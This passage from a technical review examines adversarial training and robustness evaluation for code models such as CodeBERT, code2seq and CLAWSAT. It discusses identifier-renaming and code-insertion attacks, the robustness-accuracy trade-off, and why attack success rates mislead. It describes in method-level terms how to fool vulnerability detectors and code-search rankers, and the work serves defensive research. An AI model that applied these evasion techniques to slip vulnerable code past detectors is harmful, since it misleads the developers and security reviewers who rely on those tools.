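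For SPACE, the distance is probably very large. The step length in the defect-detection experiments was 0.0005, and the last perturbation the network receives results from two steps, so its length is at most 0.001. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so a perturbation of this length, spread evenly over one embedding, would change each number by about 0.00004. The network could hardly distinguish two names whose embeddings were this close, so the ball is unlikely to contain any other useful name.

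FreeLB normally takes larger steps than SPACE. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) lists step lengths of 0.025 to 0.15 for FreeLB, which are 50 to 300 times as long as SPACE's. The difference per token is smaller, because FreeLB divides each step among all the tokens in a text, while SPACE gives each identifier its own step. If the step were divided equally among 100 tokens, FreeLB's step per token would still be 5 to 30 times as long as SPACE's for a one-token name.

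The best reply to the objection is that the attacks in the tests were real renamings, and they succeeded less often after training. A small perturbation can in principle protect against a distant name by making the loss less sensitive to embeddings in general. If *g* is the gradient at a name's embedding, a worst-case perturbation of length *r* raises the loss by about *r*‖*g*‖, so training on it favours weights that make ‖*g*‖ small. By the linear estimate that gradient attacks use, renaming token *a* to token *b* changes the loss by

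$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot g \;\le\; \|e_b-e_a\|\,\|g\|$$

where *eₐ* and *e_b* are the two embeddings. Halving the length of the gradient would halve this limit for every possible new name, including names far outside the ball.

But this limit applies to the linear estimate of the loss, and the true loss can curve between the original name and a distant one. The pressure on the gradient is also weak when *r* is 0.001, since even a gradient of length 10 would add only 0.01 to the loss. The explanation also doesn't account for the benefit of random perturbations, which raise the linear estimate about as often as they lower it. The drop in attack success is good evidence that something in the training helps, but it isn't clear that searching for the worst-case perturbation is the main reason.

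### Making the ball larger or changing its shape

Experiments on text suggest that allowing larger embedding perturbations could help. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences for a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%. Training with standard embedding perturbations raised accuracy under attack to only 24.8%, while adding real adversarial texts to the training data raised it to 38.6%. Their modified version of FreeLB, called FreeLB++, takes more steps and moves further from the original embeddings. It improved accuracy under TextFooler by 13.6% over the previous best defence.

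No comparable test exists for SPACE. Li and colleagues chose its step length by validation performance, which would favour accuracy on ordinary code over robustness. Longer steps might have made the model harder to attack but somewhat less accurate.

Another solution is to change the shape of the perturbation set. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) uses the convex hull of the permitted replacements, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings:

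$$e'=\sum_j a_j e_j,\qquad a_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j a_j=1$$

The convex hull of the permitted words' embeddings contains every permitted word, however far it is from the original, and gradient ascent can still search it. For code, this would work best with a short list of candidate names, such as the 30 that ALERT considers for each variable. If any token in the vocabulary is permitted, the hull becomes very large and includes many extreme mixtures that could make training harder. Srikant and colleagues' attack already searches such mixtures when it splits a site's weight among several tokens, but it finishes by choosing real tokens.

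### Rewrites that no perturbation can represent

Even a larger ball wouldn't cover inserted code, because the perturbation has one row for each token already in the program. It can change a token's embedding but can't add a print statement or an unused variable. SPACE also doesn't perturb keywords, so it can't represent changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It can't represent some renamings either. For example, replacing `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler` adds tokens and shifts every later token to a new position. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of language models for code, accordingly describes SPACE as a defence against variable renaming.

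The code-search results are tentative evidence that SPACE may help somewhat against transformations other than renaming. Li and colleagues do not name the three transformations in their test set, though at least one was a renaming. The three that damaged code2seq most under gradient attack were adding print statements, adding try/catch blocks and renaming parameters. If Li and colleagues used these, SPACE removed most of the performance drop even though two of the three transformations insert new code. Separate scores for each transformation would show whether the benefit extends to inserted code or comes entirely from the renaming.

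### Later work

*Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest successor to SPACE. The method also perturbs only identifiers, but it starts from random noise, adding more to names that receive more of the model's attention, and then takes three gradient steps. The models predict which of 91 types of vulnerability a C or C++ function contains. F1 rose from 59.7 to 72.8 for CodeBERT, from 62.6 to 73.9 for GraphCodeBERT, and from 64.3 to 74.8 for CodeT5, another pre-trained code model.

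Chen and colleagues present these gains as evidence of robustness, but they measured them on unmodified code and did not attack the models. They also say their method discards perturbations that would change how data flows through the program. It is hard to see what this check could detect, because adding a small vector to an embedding doesn't produce a renamed program to analyse. Their best limit on the size of the perturbation was ε = 0.02. With CodeT5, F1 was 73.4 at 0.01, 74.8 at 0.02 and 71.1 at 0.05, so too large a limit hurts performance on unmodified code.

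For large language models, *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed embeddings with real changes to the text. In its experiments, earlier methods that relied on only one of these generalized poorly. Training for code could similarly use embedding perturbations in most batches and add a smaller number of real rewrites, including inserted statements.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses embedding perturbations mathematically, using a simplified network. The network's inputs are continuous vectors, so the analysis does not address the gap between perturbed embeddings and discrete names.

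Perturbing embeddings can also take too much compute, even though it avoids rewriting programs. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, used FreeLB on a small language model but not on a larger one, because FreeLB requires repeated forward passes. For the larger model, it used a penalty for inconsistent predictions instead, which had given an identical score on the small model.

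He, Xu and colleagues (2026) train on rewritten programs instead of perturbed embeddings. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, they continue pre-training CodeBERT-style models on randomly rewritten functions, and train them to give all versions of a function similar vectors. The six rewrites include converting loops and reversing `if` statements, which embedding perturbations can't represent. On transformed programs, the median improvement was 8.1 points for finding equivalent programs and 3.6 points for classifying programs by the problem they solve, which recovered only part of the performance lost to the rewrites. The tests used the same family of rewrites as the training, and He and colleagues claim robustness only to that family.

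## Does robustness cost accuracy on ordinary code?

Researchers usually expect image classifiers trained against worst-case changes to do somewhat worse on unmodified images. For code models, published results range from a loss of 3.6 points of F1 on unmodified programs to a gain of 7.5. Some of this spread comes from the tasks, but much of it seems to come from training differences that have little to do with robustness.

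### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness reduces accuracy. It constructs a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the adversary's changes are too small to flip it. Each of the other features is only weakly predictive, following a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

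With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 such features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of that average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

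Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where *p* is the reliability of the strong feature. With *p* = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. Robustness therefore costs about five points of accuracy, and more training data can't remove this cost because it is a property of the problem.

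Names in code are like the weak features, because they carry a lot of information and anyone can change them. When code2vec trained without variable names, renaming could no longer affect it, but its F1 was 90.4 on programs that the original model had named correctly. (This overstates the cost a little, since even an ordinary retrained model would get some of those programs wrong.)

The analogy is weaker for an adversary limited to one edit, because in the proof the adversary can shift all the weak features at once. In the sorting routine from the code2vec attacks, renaming `array` leaves the variables `swapped` and `temp` unchanged. A model that never relied on just one name could keep using names safely, and would then lose accuracy mainly on methods with a single informative name.

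### The case against

The main counterargument is that the rewrites don't change the correct answer. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider changes that leave the distribution of correct answers as it was:

$$P(y \mid x') = P(y \mid x)$$

They point out that people recognize images correctly despite such changes, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate must exist.

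In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for classes whose examples are always at least 2*r* apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct under any change smaller than *r*, because such a change can't bring the input closer to a wrong class than to its own. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the closest training images from different classes are 0.21 apart, while adversaries typically change each pixel by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

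Whether this argument applies to code depends on the task. For programs, separation means the adversary can't turn two programs with different correct answers into the same program. Defect detection meets this condition if the rewrites preserve behaviour, because a vulnerable function stays vulnerable whatever its variables are called.

Method naming does not meet this condition. Suppose one method, `getWidth`, consists of `return this.width;` and another, `getHeight`, consists of `return this.height;`. An adversary that can rename fields can turn either body into the other. A model that uses the field name has a clean F1 of 100, but under attack it predicts `getHeight` for `getWidth` and scores 50. A model that always predicts just `get` scores 67 with or without an attack. Training for the worst case favours the second model, whose robust F1 is 17 points higher and clean F1 33 points lower.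 The renaming leaves the dataset's answer unchanged but removes the evidence for it, so the equation above doesn't hold.

Even when an ideal model exists, training may not find it. It is hard to tell from a function's behaviour alone whether it is vulnerable, and a model can more easily rely on names. Tsipras and colleagues make the same point about image benchmarks, where some of the best networks' accuracy may come from features that an adversary can manipulate.

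### How correct examples can still do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues also show that training on correctly labelled extra examples can raise the error on ordinary inputs when data is limited. Suppose a model predicts a number from two features. The true answer equals the first feature, and the second is irrelevant. The original training data contains no information about either feature, and training picks the smallest weights that fit, so both weights are 0. If we then add one correct example in which both features and the answer are 1, both weights become 0.5.

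The first weight has moved closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from it. If the features are independent, have mean 0 and have variances of 1 and 5 in ordinary data, the average squared error rises from 1 to

$$0.5^2\times 1 + 0.5^2\times 5 = 1.5$$

Something similar could happen with code. A model that learns to ignore `if (false)` blocks might also give less weight to real `if` statements.

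More data would reduce this problem. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between normal and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much robust classifiers depend on the amount of training data. But Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on images of handwritten digits, that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples and lowered it when there were many. They attribute this to attacked examples working like data augmentation when data is scarce, a benefit that fades as real examples accumulate.

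Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, which uses a normally trained model to label extra inputs and trains the robust model to match those labels. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training. The method could suit code well because unlabelled programs are plentiful.

### Mixing the clean and adversarial losses

Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected adversarial training to lower clean F1, so they kept the original programs in the loss:

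$$\sum_i \big[\lambda\,L(w,x_i,y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{adv}}(w,x_i,y_i)\big]$$

*L*-adv is the loss on the attacked version of program *xᵢ*. Setting λ to 1 gives normal training, and setting it to 0 gives the pure min-max objective. The value used, λ = 0.4, came from a grid search and gives *L*-adv 60% of the weight.

The clean term reduces the risk of losing accuracy on ordinary code but doesn't remove it. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.2 on a program and 1.6 on its worst rewrite, and another has losses of 0.7 and 0.8. With λ = 0.4, the mixed losses are 1.04 and 0.76, so minimizing the mixed loss selects the second set, even though its probability of the correct answer on the original program is only 50%, compared with 82% for the first. The first set has the lower mixed loss only if λ is above about 0.62.

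The mixed loss resembles TRADES, a training method for images that Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split the robust error into the error on unmodified inputs and the extra error from inputs near the boundary between classes. If a model misclassifies 20% of unmodified inputs and an attack makes it misclassify another 60%, the robust error is 80%. TRADES lets developers choose how much weight to give each part.

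*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tests adversarial fine-tuning that mixes in batches of normal training data, which are meant to preserve a code-search model's ability to answer ordinary queries. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that performance on real-world code can fall if the transformed training programs are incorrect or lack diversity.

### Adversarial pre-training in CLAWSAT

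CLAWSAT is the most direct challenge to the trade-off in code. Jia and colleagues change both pre-training and fine-tuning to try to improve clean and robust F1 together.

The pre-training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors for two versions *a* and *b* of the same program and pushes different programs apart:

$$\ell(a,b) = -\log\frac{e^{s(a,b)/t}}{\sum_{k\ne a} e^{s(a,k)/t}}$$

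where *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors, *t* is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum covers everything else in the batch, including *b*. (The full loss averages this over both directions.) An earlier method, ContraCode, uses only random rewrites. Jia and colleagues add an adversarial rewrite, chosen by gradient to make its vector as different as possible from the original's. They call this step CLAW, and it minimizes

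$$\ell(P,P_{\text{rand}}) + \ell(P_{\text{rand}},P_{\text{adv}})$$

where *P* is the original program and the other two are its random and adversarial rewrites.

For example, if *t* = 0.5 and the batch has two other programs, each with a similarity of 0.1 to *P*, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 to *P* gives a loss of 0.34. If the adversary finds a name that lowers the rewrite's similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.64, and training moves the two vectors closer together. The loss needs no labels, so training can use any collection of functions.

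Jia and colleagues tested the pre-training separately by freezing the encoder and training only the part of the network that produces the output. On Python summarization, where the model describes a function in a few words, ContraCode had a clean F1 of 25.46 and a robust F1 of 15.47. CLAW had 25.45 and 19.05, so its adversarial rewrites improved robustness with almost no change in clean F1. When they fine-tuned all the weights normally, CLAW's lead in robust F1 shrank to 1.0 point.

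### Staggered adversarial training

Jia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overwrites what the network learned in pre-training, and that ordinary adversarial training does this more than normal training. It attacks every batch as it comes up. Their alternative, staggered adversarial training, puts the attacks in a separate pass:

1. In each epoch, train on every batch of original programs.
2. At the end of every τ-th epoch, go through the batches again, attack each one and train on the result.

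CLAWSAT combines CLAW pre-training with this schedule, using τ = 1. The table gives clean F1 followed by robust F1 under an attack that edits one site. Scores are averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.35. In the completion task, the model predicts the next six tokens, and in clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of code are equivalent.

| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Python summarization | Java summarization | Python completion | Java clone detection |
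|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, normal | 33.33 / 26.16 | 38.42 / 29.89 | 56.72 / 53.89 | 67.20 / 64.35 |
| None, adversarial | 33.03 / 32.20 | 37.81 / 34.86 | 55.40 / 55.34 | 66.12 / 65.84 |
| ContraCode, normal | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.37 / 33.01 | 57.70 / 54.83 | 69.25 / 68.86 |
| CLAW, normal | 36.57 / 29.97 | 41.23 / 33.53 | 57.65 / 54.75 | 69.63 / 68.95 |
| CLAW, adversarial | 32.97 / 32.65 | 38.86 / 36.10 | 57.44 / 57.12 | 69.40 / 69.00 |
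| CLAW, staggered | 42.12 / 40.70 | 41.77 / 38.80 | 58.80 / 57.21 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

On Python summarization, ordinary adversarial training lowers CLAW's clean F1 from 36.57 to 32.97, about the level of a network with no pre-training. It also moves the encoder's weights farther during fine-tuning, a distance of 323 compared with 208 for normal training and 233 for the staggered schedule. Both results are consistent with the idea that ordinary adversarial training overwrites the pre-trained weights.

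On Python summarization with an LSTM, the staggered schedule reaches a clean F1 of 42.12 and a robust F1 of 40.70, gains of 5.8 and 11.7 points over ContraCode. (The paper's text gives these gains as nearly 8% and 14.7%, which doesn't match its table.) The gain in clean F1 is much smaller on the other tasks. Compared with CLAW and normal fine-tuning, it is 1.2 points for completion, 0.5 for Java summarization and 0.1 for clone detection. With a transformer instead of an LSTM, the gain on Python summarization is 1.0 point. These results are good evidence that robustness need not lower clean F1, but the improvement is large only for the LSTM on Python summarization.

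Most of that improvement comes from the fine-tuning schedule. Applying the same schedule to ContraCode gives a clean F1 of 41.01 and a robust F1 of 39.80 on Python summarization, so adversarial pre-training adds only about one point to each.

### Attack frequency, sites and types of edit

Jia and colleagues tried different attack intervals and got the best combination of clean and robust F1 with one attacked pass per epoch (τ = 1). However, shorter intervals also mean more training. Over ten epochs, the network makes ten passes over the original programs at either τ = 1 or τ = 10, but it makes ten additional passes over attacked programs at τ = 1 and only one at τ = 10. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether frequent attacks help because of their timing or because the network trains for longer.

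CLAWSAT was trained against changes at a single site, but it also remained robust when the attack changed more sites. The table gives robust F1 on Python summarization.

| Sites attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraCode | 28.97 | 28.29 | 27.32 | 26.24 | 25.14 |
| CLAWSAT | 40.70 | 40.58 | 39.67 | 38.90 | 38.10 |

The type of edit used in fine-tuning affects robustness more than clean F1. When pre-training uses both types, fine-tuning on replaced tokens alone gives a clean F1 of 42.66 and a robust F1 of 40.54, about the same as fine-tuning on both. Fine-tuning on inserted statements alone gives 41.39 and 34.91. Learning to ignore inserted code evidently does little to protect against renaming.

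The paper is inconsistent about the size of the trade-off on Python summarization. For ContraCode with ordinary adversarial training, one table gives 32.80 clean and 32.39 robust, while another gives 35.88 and 31.29. Adversarial training lowered clean F1 by 3.5 points according to the first table, but by only 0.4 according to the second. This difference is far larger than the variation between runs, and the paper doesn't explain it. The Java figures are the same in both tables.

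### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how the clean score changes from normal to adversarial training, in accuracy points for Bielik and Vechev and F1 points for the others.

| Experiment | Training programs | Change in clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik and Vechev, five networks | Attacked only | −0.6 to −1.3 |
| Jia and colleagues, no pre-training | Attacked in every batch | −0.3 to −1.3 |
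| Jia and colleagues, CLAW | Attacked in every batch | −0.2 to −3.6 |
| Jia and colleagues, CLAW, staggered | Original, then attacked | +0.1 to +5.6 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, code2seq | Original and attacked | −0.1 to +2.2 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, token-sequence model | Original and attacked | +2.9 to +7.5 |

Scores on unmodified code tend to fall when training replaces the original programs with attacked versions, and to hold steady or rise when training uses both. This pattern isn't certain, because Jia and colleagues don't say whether their ordinary adversarial training kept a separate loss on the original programs.

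The results that conflict most come from two LSTMs trained on functions from py150. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean F1 from 34.3 to 41.8, while Jia and colleagues found almost no change, from 33.3 to 33.0. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used no pre-training, yet their 41.8 is close to the 42.1 of CLAWSAT, which uses contrastive pre-training. The experiments differ in their data samples and attacks, but something other than contrastive pre-training seems able to raise this kind of network's clean F1 from about 34 to about 42.

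The search for damaging tokens is not that ingredient. The table gives clean F1 in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, averaged over their four datasets.

| Training | Token-sequence model | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| Augmentation | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| Worst of eight, random tokens | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| Worst of eight, gradient-chosen tokens | 39.1 | 40.4 |

Random tokens raise the token-sequence model's clean F1 by exactly as much as gradient-chosen ones.

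Extra training examples can't be the full explanation, because augmentation also gives the network two versions of each program and raises the average by only 0.4 points. The variety of the examples may matter more than their number. If each program's random rewrite was drawn only once, augmentation gave the network the same two versions in all ten epochs, whereas the other two methods can switch between eight transformations and fill the holes with different tokens as training goes on.

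This variety could act as regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training data. The difference between the two networks supports this explanation. code2seq already receives a new random sample of paths in every iteration, so it had less to gain from varied rewrites than the token-sequence model, which otherwise receives the same text every time. The experiments also used only part of each dataset, and regularization usually helps most when data is limited.

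Other regularizers can improve both accuracy and robustness without any adversary. In the thesis *Data Augmentation for Boosting Source Code Learning*, Dong (2023) trained code models on blends of an original program and a rewritten one, and reports better accuracy and robustness than with other forms of augmentation. Some useful methods in the thesis slightly break the program's syntax. For images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to robust training methods improved both clean and robust accuracy.

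The normally trained token-sequence model may also have been undertrained. It was trained for half as many epochs as code2seq, and adversarial training brought it almost level with the normally trained code2seq. The same concern applies to CLAWSAT, whose schedule makes about twice as many weight updates as normal fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues report that ten epochs were enough for "practical convergence", but they don't test whether ten more epochs on the original programs would have helped.

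Bielik and Vechev's networks had fewer of these advantages. Their adversarial training used only the attacked versions, and their normal training already included dropout. Edits such as replacing `x` with `[x, 5][0]` also made their files very unlike ordinary code. Their small dataset could have made regularization more valuable, but it could equally have increased the harm that Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to extra examples.

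The theoretical trade-off seems to play a small part in these differences. It should be strongest in method naming, where names carry information that no model can recover after an attack, yet clean scores rose most there. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the trade-off appears only when clean accuracy exceeds what the strong feature can provide. A model with an F1 of about 40 may still be well below the corresponding limit for code, so better training can improve both its clean and robust scores. The trade-off could become visible in more accurate models.

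### What a fair comparison would need

Neither Ramakrishnan and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues gave normal training as much compute as adversarial training. By the earlier estimates, a baseline with the same compute as Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method could train for about 130 epochs instead of 10 with the token-sequence model, or 174 instead of 20 with code2seq. It would probably start to overfit long before then, so researchers should keep the checkpoint with the best validation score and use the remaining compute to tune dropout, train a larger network or train on the programs left out of the sample.

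A second baseline should train on new random rewrites in every epoch, with the same number of weight updates as adversarial training. If it matched the adversarially trained model's clean score, the gain would come from the variety of the rewrites. For CLAWSAT, the simplest test is to replace the attacked pass with a second pass over the original programs, and then with a pass over random rewrites. Running the staggered schedule without contrastive pre-training would show how much the pre-training contributes.

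Each comparison should report clean and robust scores on the same test programs, over several runs and several values of λ. Attack success rates alone can miss a loss of accuracy on ordinary code. Srikant and colleagues evaluated their adversarially trained models only by the share of correct words that an attack changed, so a model that had become worse at naming ordinary methods could still have looked like an improvement.

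## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

A model's score under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked a CodeBERT vulnerability detector that correctly classified 63.8% of unmodified C functions. The renaming attack ALERT changed 50.5% of the detector's correct predictions, leaving a robust accuracy of 32%, while their own attack, Strike, changed 98.9%, leaving 0.7%.

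Strike uses a language model to write unused code and equivalent control structures for each program, then searches for identifier names that make the target model fail. It can make more kinds of edits than ALERT, but this is probably not the main reason for the difference in their results. Across three tasks, Strike's average success rate against CodeBERT was 77%, and it was still 63% when Strike could only rename identifiers.

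A reported score is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy because no search tries everything. Let *c(z)* be 1 if the model is right about rewrite *z* and 0 if it is wrong. The adversary may use any rewrite in the perturbation set *U(x)*, but the search tries only a subset *S(x)*, so

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z\in U(x)} c(z)\Big]}_{\text{worst-case accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z\in S(x)} c(z)\Big]}_{\text{measured accuracy}}$$

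Testing can show that a program is vulnerable by finding one rewrite that changes the model's prediction, but it can't rule out that an untested rewrite would do the same. Certification, a proof that no permitted rewrite changes the prediction, would give a lower limit on robustness.

Combining attacks can lower the upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose a model is correct on 500 of 1,000 programs under one attack and on 450 under another, but only 300 programs survive both. Its robust accuracy is then at most 30%, although the stronger attack alone would put the limit at 45%.

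The reported gain from adversarial training is the difference between two scores, each an upper limit on a model's worst-case score, so it could be too high or too low. If a normally trained model scores 20 under attack and an adversarially trained one scores 33, the gain appears to be 13 points. But if a perfect search would reduce these scores to 15 and 16, the real gain is one point.

Computing time also limits the search. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare compiled programs, and allowed up to two hours to transform each program. The paper notes that a motivated attacker could spend longer.

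### Drawing more sequences

Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew up to fifty random sequences to check whether ten were enough for their five-step attack. The table gives the full results for the adversarially trained token-sequence model they tested.

| Sequences tried | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 under attack | 29.7 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

Each additional ten sequences lowers F1 by less than the previous ten, with drops of 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 points. Drawing many more sequences the same way would probably lower F1 only a little further.

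The check also supports the comparison with normal training. The normally trained model scored 9.8 with ten sequences, and more sequences should only lower its score. The adversarially trained model's score with fifty sequences is still 17.6 points above that 9.8.

A flat curve doesn't rule out rare sequences that do a lot of damage. If one in a thousand of the 32,768 possible sequences fools the model on a given program, there are about 33 such sequences, but fifty random draws would have only a 5% chance of including one.

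The check also changes only the number of sequences. In each sequence, the attack still picks the variable to rename at random and fills each hole with a single token chosen by one gradient step. A more careful choice of variables or tokens might lower the score further. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report the check for only one of their 32 models, so it is unclear whether ten sequences are enough for code2seq.

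### How attack success rates mislead

The attack success rate can favour the worse of two models. Suppose 1,000 programs are used to test models A and B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 700 | 600 |
| Lost under attack | 400 | 300 |
| Attack success rate | 57% | 50% |
| Right after the attack | 300 | 300 |

Model B has the lower attack success rate, but both models are correct on 300 programs under attack, and A is correct on 100 more without it. Those 100 answers all become wrong under attack, which raises A's attack success rate without making A less accurate than B.

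Success rates also vary greatly with the data. In the original ALERT experiments, the attack changed 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions about vulnerabilities in functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. Du, Wen and colleagues (*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, 2023) ran ALERT on CodeBERT models trained on two suites of Java test programs, OWASP and Juliet. It succeeded in 4.2% of cases on OWASP and 0.14% on Juliet. CodeBERT was 98.7% accurate on OWASP before the attack, so the test programs may contain obvious clues that ALERT's renaming doesn't remove. A low success rate on such a suite is weak evidence that CodeBERT would resist attack on real projects.

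For tasks with free-text answers, the definition of a successful attack can exaggerate the damage. Du et al. and Duan et al. both count an attack on a code summary as successful if the summary's BLEU-4 score falls to zero, which they take to mean that it shares no four consecutive words with the reference. Suppose the reference is "return the index of the given object" and the attacked model writes "finds where an object appears in a list". The new summary is accurate, but the attack counts as a success. Du et al. report that MHM succeeded against CodeBERT in 93.8% of cases by this measure. They describe the resulting summaries as completely irrelevant, which a BLEU-4 score of zero can't establish.

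### When gradients stop being useful

A gradient attack can miss damaging rewrites that still exist because the gradient no longer points to them. In the earlier example with four variable names, the attack replaced `item` with `list` at a step size of 10 but kept `item` at a step size of 1. If training makes the gradient ten times smaller, a step size of 10 has the effect that 1 had before, so the attack keeps `item`. Renaming the variable to `done` might still make the network fail.

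Comparing a gradient attack with random search is a simple check, because a working gradient attack should do more damage than random choices. The table lists F1 scores under the one-step attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, averaged over their four datasets.

| Model and training | Random tokens | Gradient-chosen tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-sequence model, normal | 26.0 | 19.7 | 6.3 |
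| Token-sequence model, adversarial | 35.2 | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| code2seq, normal | 27.6 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| code2seq, adversarial | 30.5 | 28.1 | 2.4 |

After adversarial training, gradient-chosen tokens still do more damage than tokens chosen without gradients on all four datasets, so the gradients are still of some use. But their advantage shrinks by more than half for code2seq and by almost three quarters for the token-sequence model. This could be because the networks learned to ignore the inserted tokens, or because their gradients became a poorer guide to which tokens do damage.

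An experiment by Srikant and colleagues favours the first explanation. Smoothing the jagged loss raised their attack's success rate by 7 points against a normally trained token-sequence model, but by only 0.2 points against one trained with the baseline attack. If a jagged loss had made the baseline attack miss many damaging rewrites against the second model, smoothing should have raised the success rate more.

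Smoothing still relies on gradients, so a stronger check would be to attack the same adversarially trained models with a long search that uses only their outputs, such as MHM.

### Stored programs and fresh attacks

Adversarial programs saved from an attack on an earlier version of a model are an easier test than a new attack, as the discussion of one-shot fine-tuning explained. *Vulnerable Code Search* measures how much easier they can be. Its attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant function so that a code-search model ranks the function highly for a chosen query. The paper measures damage by how much the attack raises the similarity between the function's vector and the query's, where identical vectors score 100.

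The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a pre-trained code model, to give attacked functions a low similarity to the targeted query. They trained one version only on data with attacked functions and the other on ordinary search data as well. The table gives each model's mean reciprocal rank on ordinary queries, then the average rise in similarity under three attacks. OASIS is a different code-search model.

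| Model | Ordinary search | Stored attack on original model | Stored attack on OASIS | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeT5+ | 72.4 | 39.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuned with attacked functions only | 34.1 | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture | 72.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

Fine-tuning on the mixture removes 90% of the attack's effect on the stored test without making ordinary search worse. It removes only 13% of the effect of a fresh attack on the fine-tuned model. The model seems to have learned to recognize the particular names that worked before, and the fresh attack finds others.

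The version fine-tuned without ordinary search data resists a fresh attack, but its search score falls by more than half. These results apply to fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacked programs, and don't show that training would fail in the same way if the attack were repeated as the model changes.

### Attacks that were not used in training

A model tested with the same attack it was trained against may have learned patterns specific to that attack. Two experiments from 2021 reached different results when they used another team's attack to test models trained against the kind of gradient search that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used.

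In Srikant and colleagues' experiment, the strongest attack did only about one point better than the baseline attack used in training. Both attacks chose from the same transformations and vocabulary, so only the search differed. When Springer and colleagues used five-part variable names, which the training attack could not produce, most of the protection disappeared. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against a better search over familiar rewrites, but much less against new kinds of rewrites.

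Robustness figures also depend on how many sites in a program the attack may edit. The strongest attack of Srikant and colleagues succeeded against a normally trained model in about 50% of cases with five sites and 60% with twenty. CLAWSAT stayed robust as the number of sites rose from one to five, but we can't infer from this how robust it would be with twenty.

In a recent test, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on programs from one attack at a time, then tested them on programs that other attacks had generated from separate functions. The models had misclassified all the test programs before fine-tuning. The table gives the average percentage of Strike's programs that the three models classified correctly after fine-tuning.

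| Task | Attack used for fine-tuning | Correct on Strike's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Strike | 68.6 |
| Vulnerability detection | CODA | 55.4 |
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 50.8 |
| Recognizing equivalent code | ITGen | 77.7 |
| Recognizing equivalent code | BeamAttack | 75.1 |

ALERT, ITGen and BeamAttack only rename identifiers, while CODA also makes structural edits and Strike also inserts and restructures code. Vulnerability detectors trained on ALERT's programs did no better than chance on Strike's. Training on Strike's programs worked better, but the detectors still misclassified almost a third of them. Training on renaming attacks gave more protection against Strike when the task was to recognize equivalent code, despite Strike's other edits.

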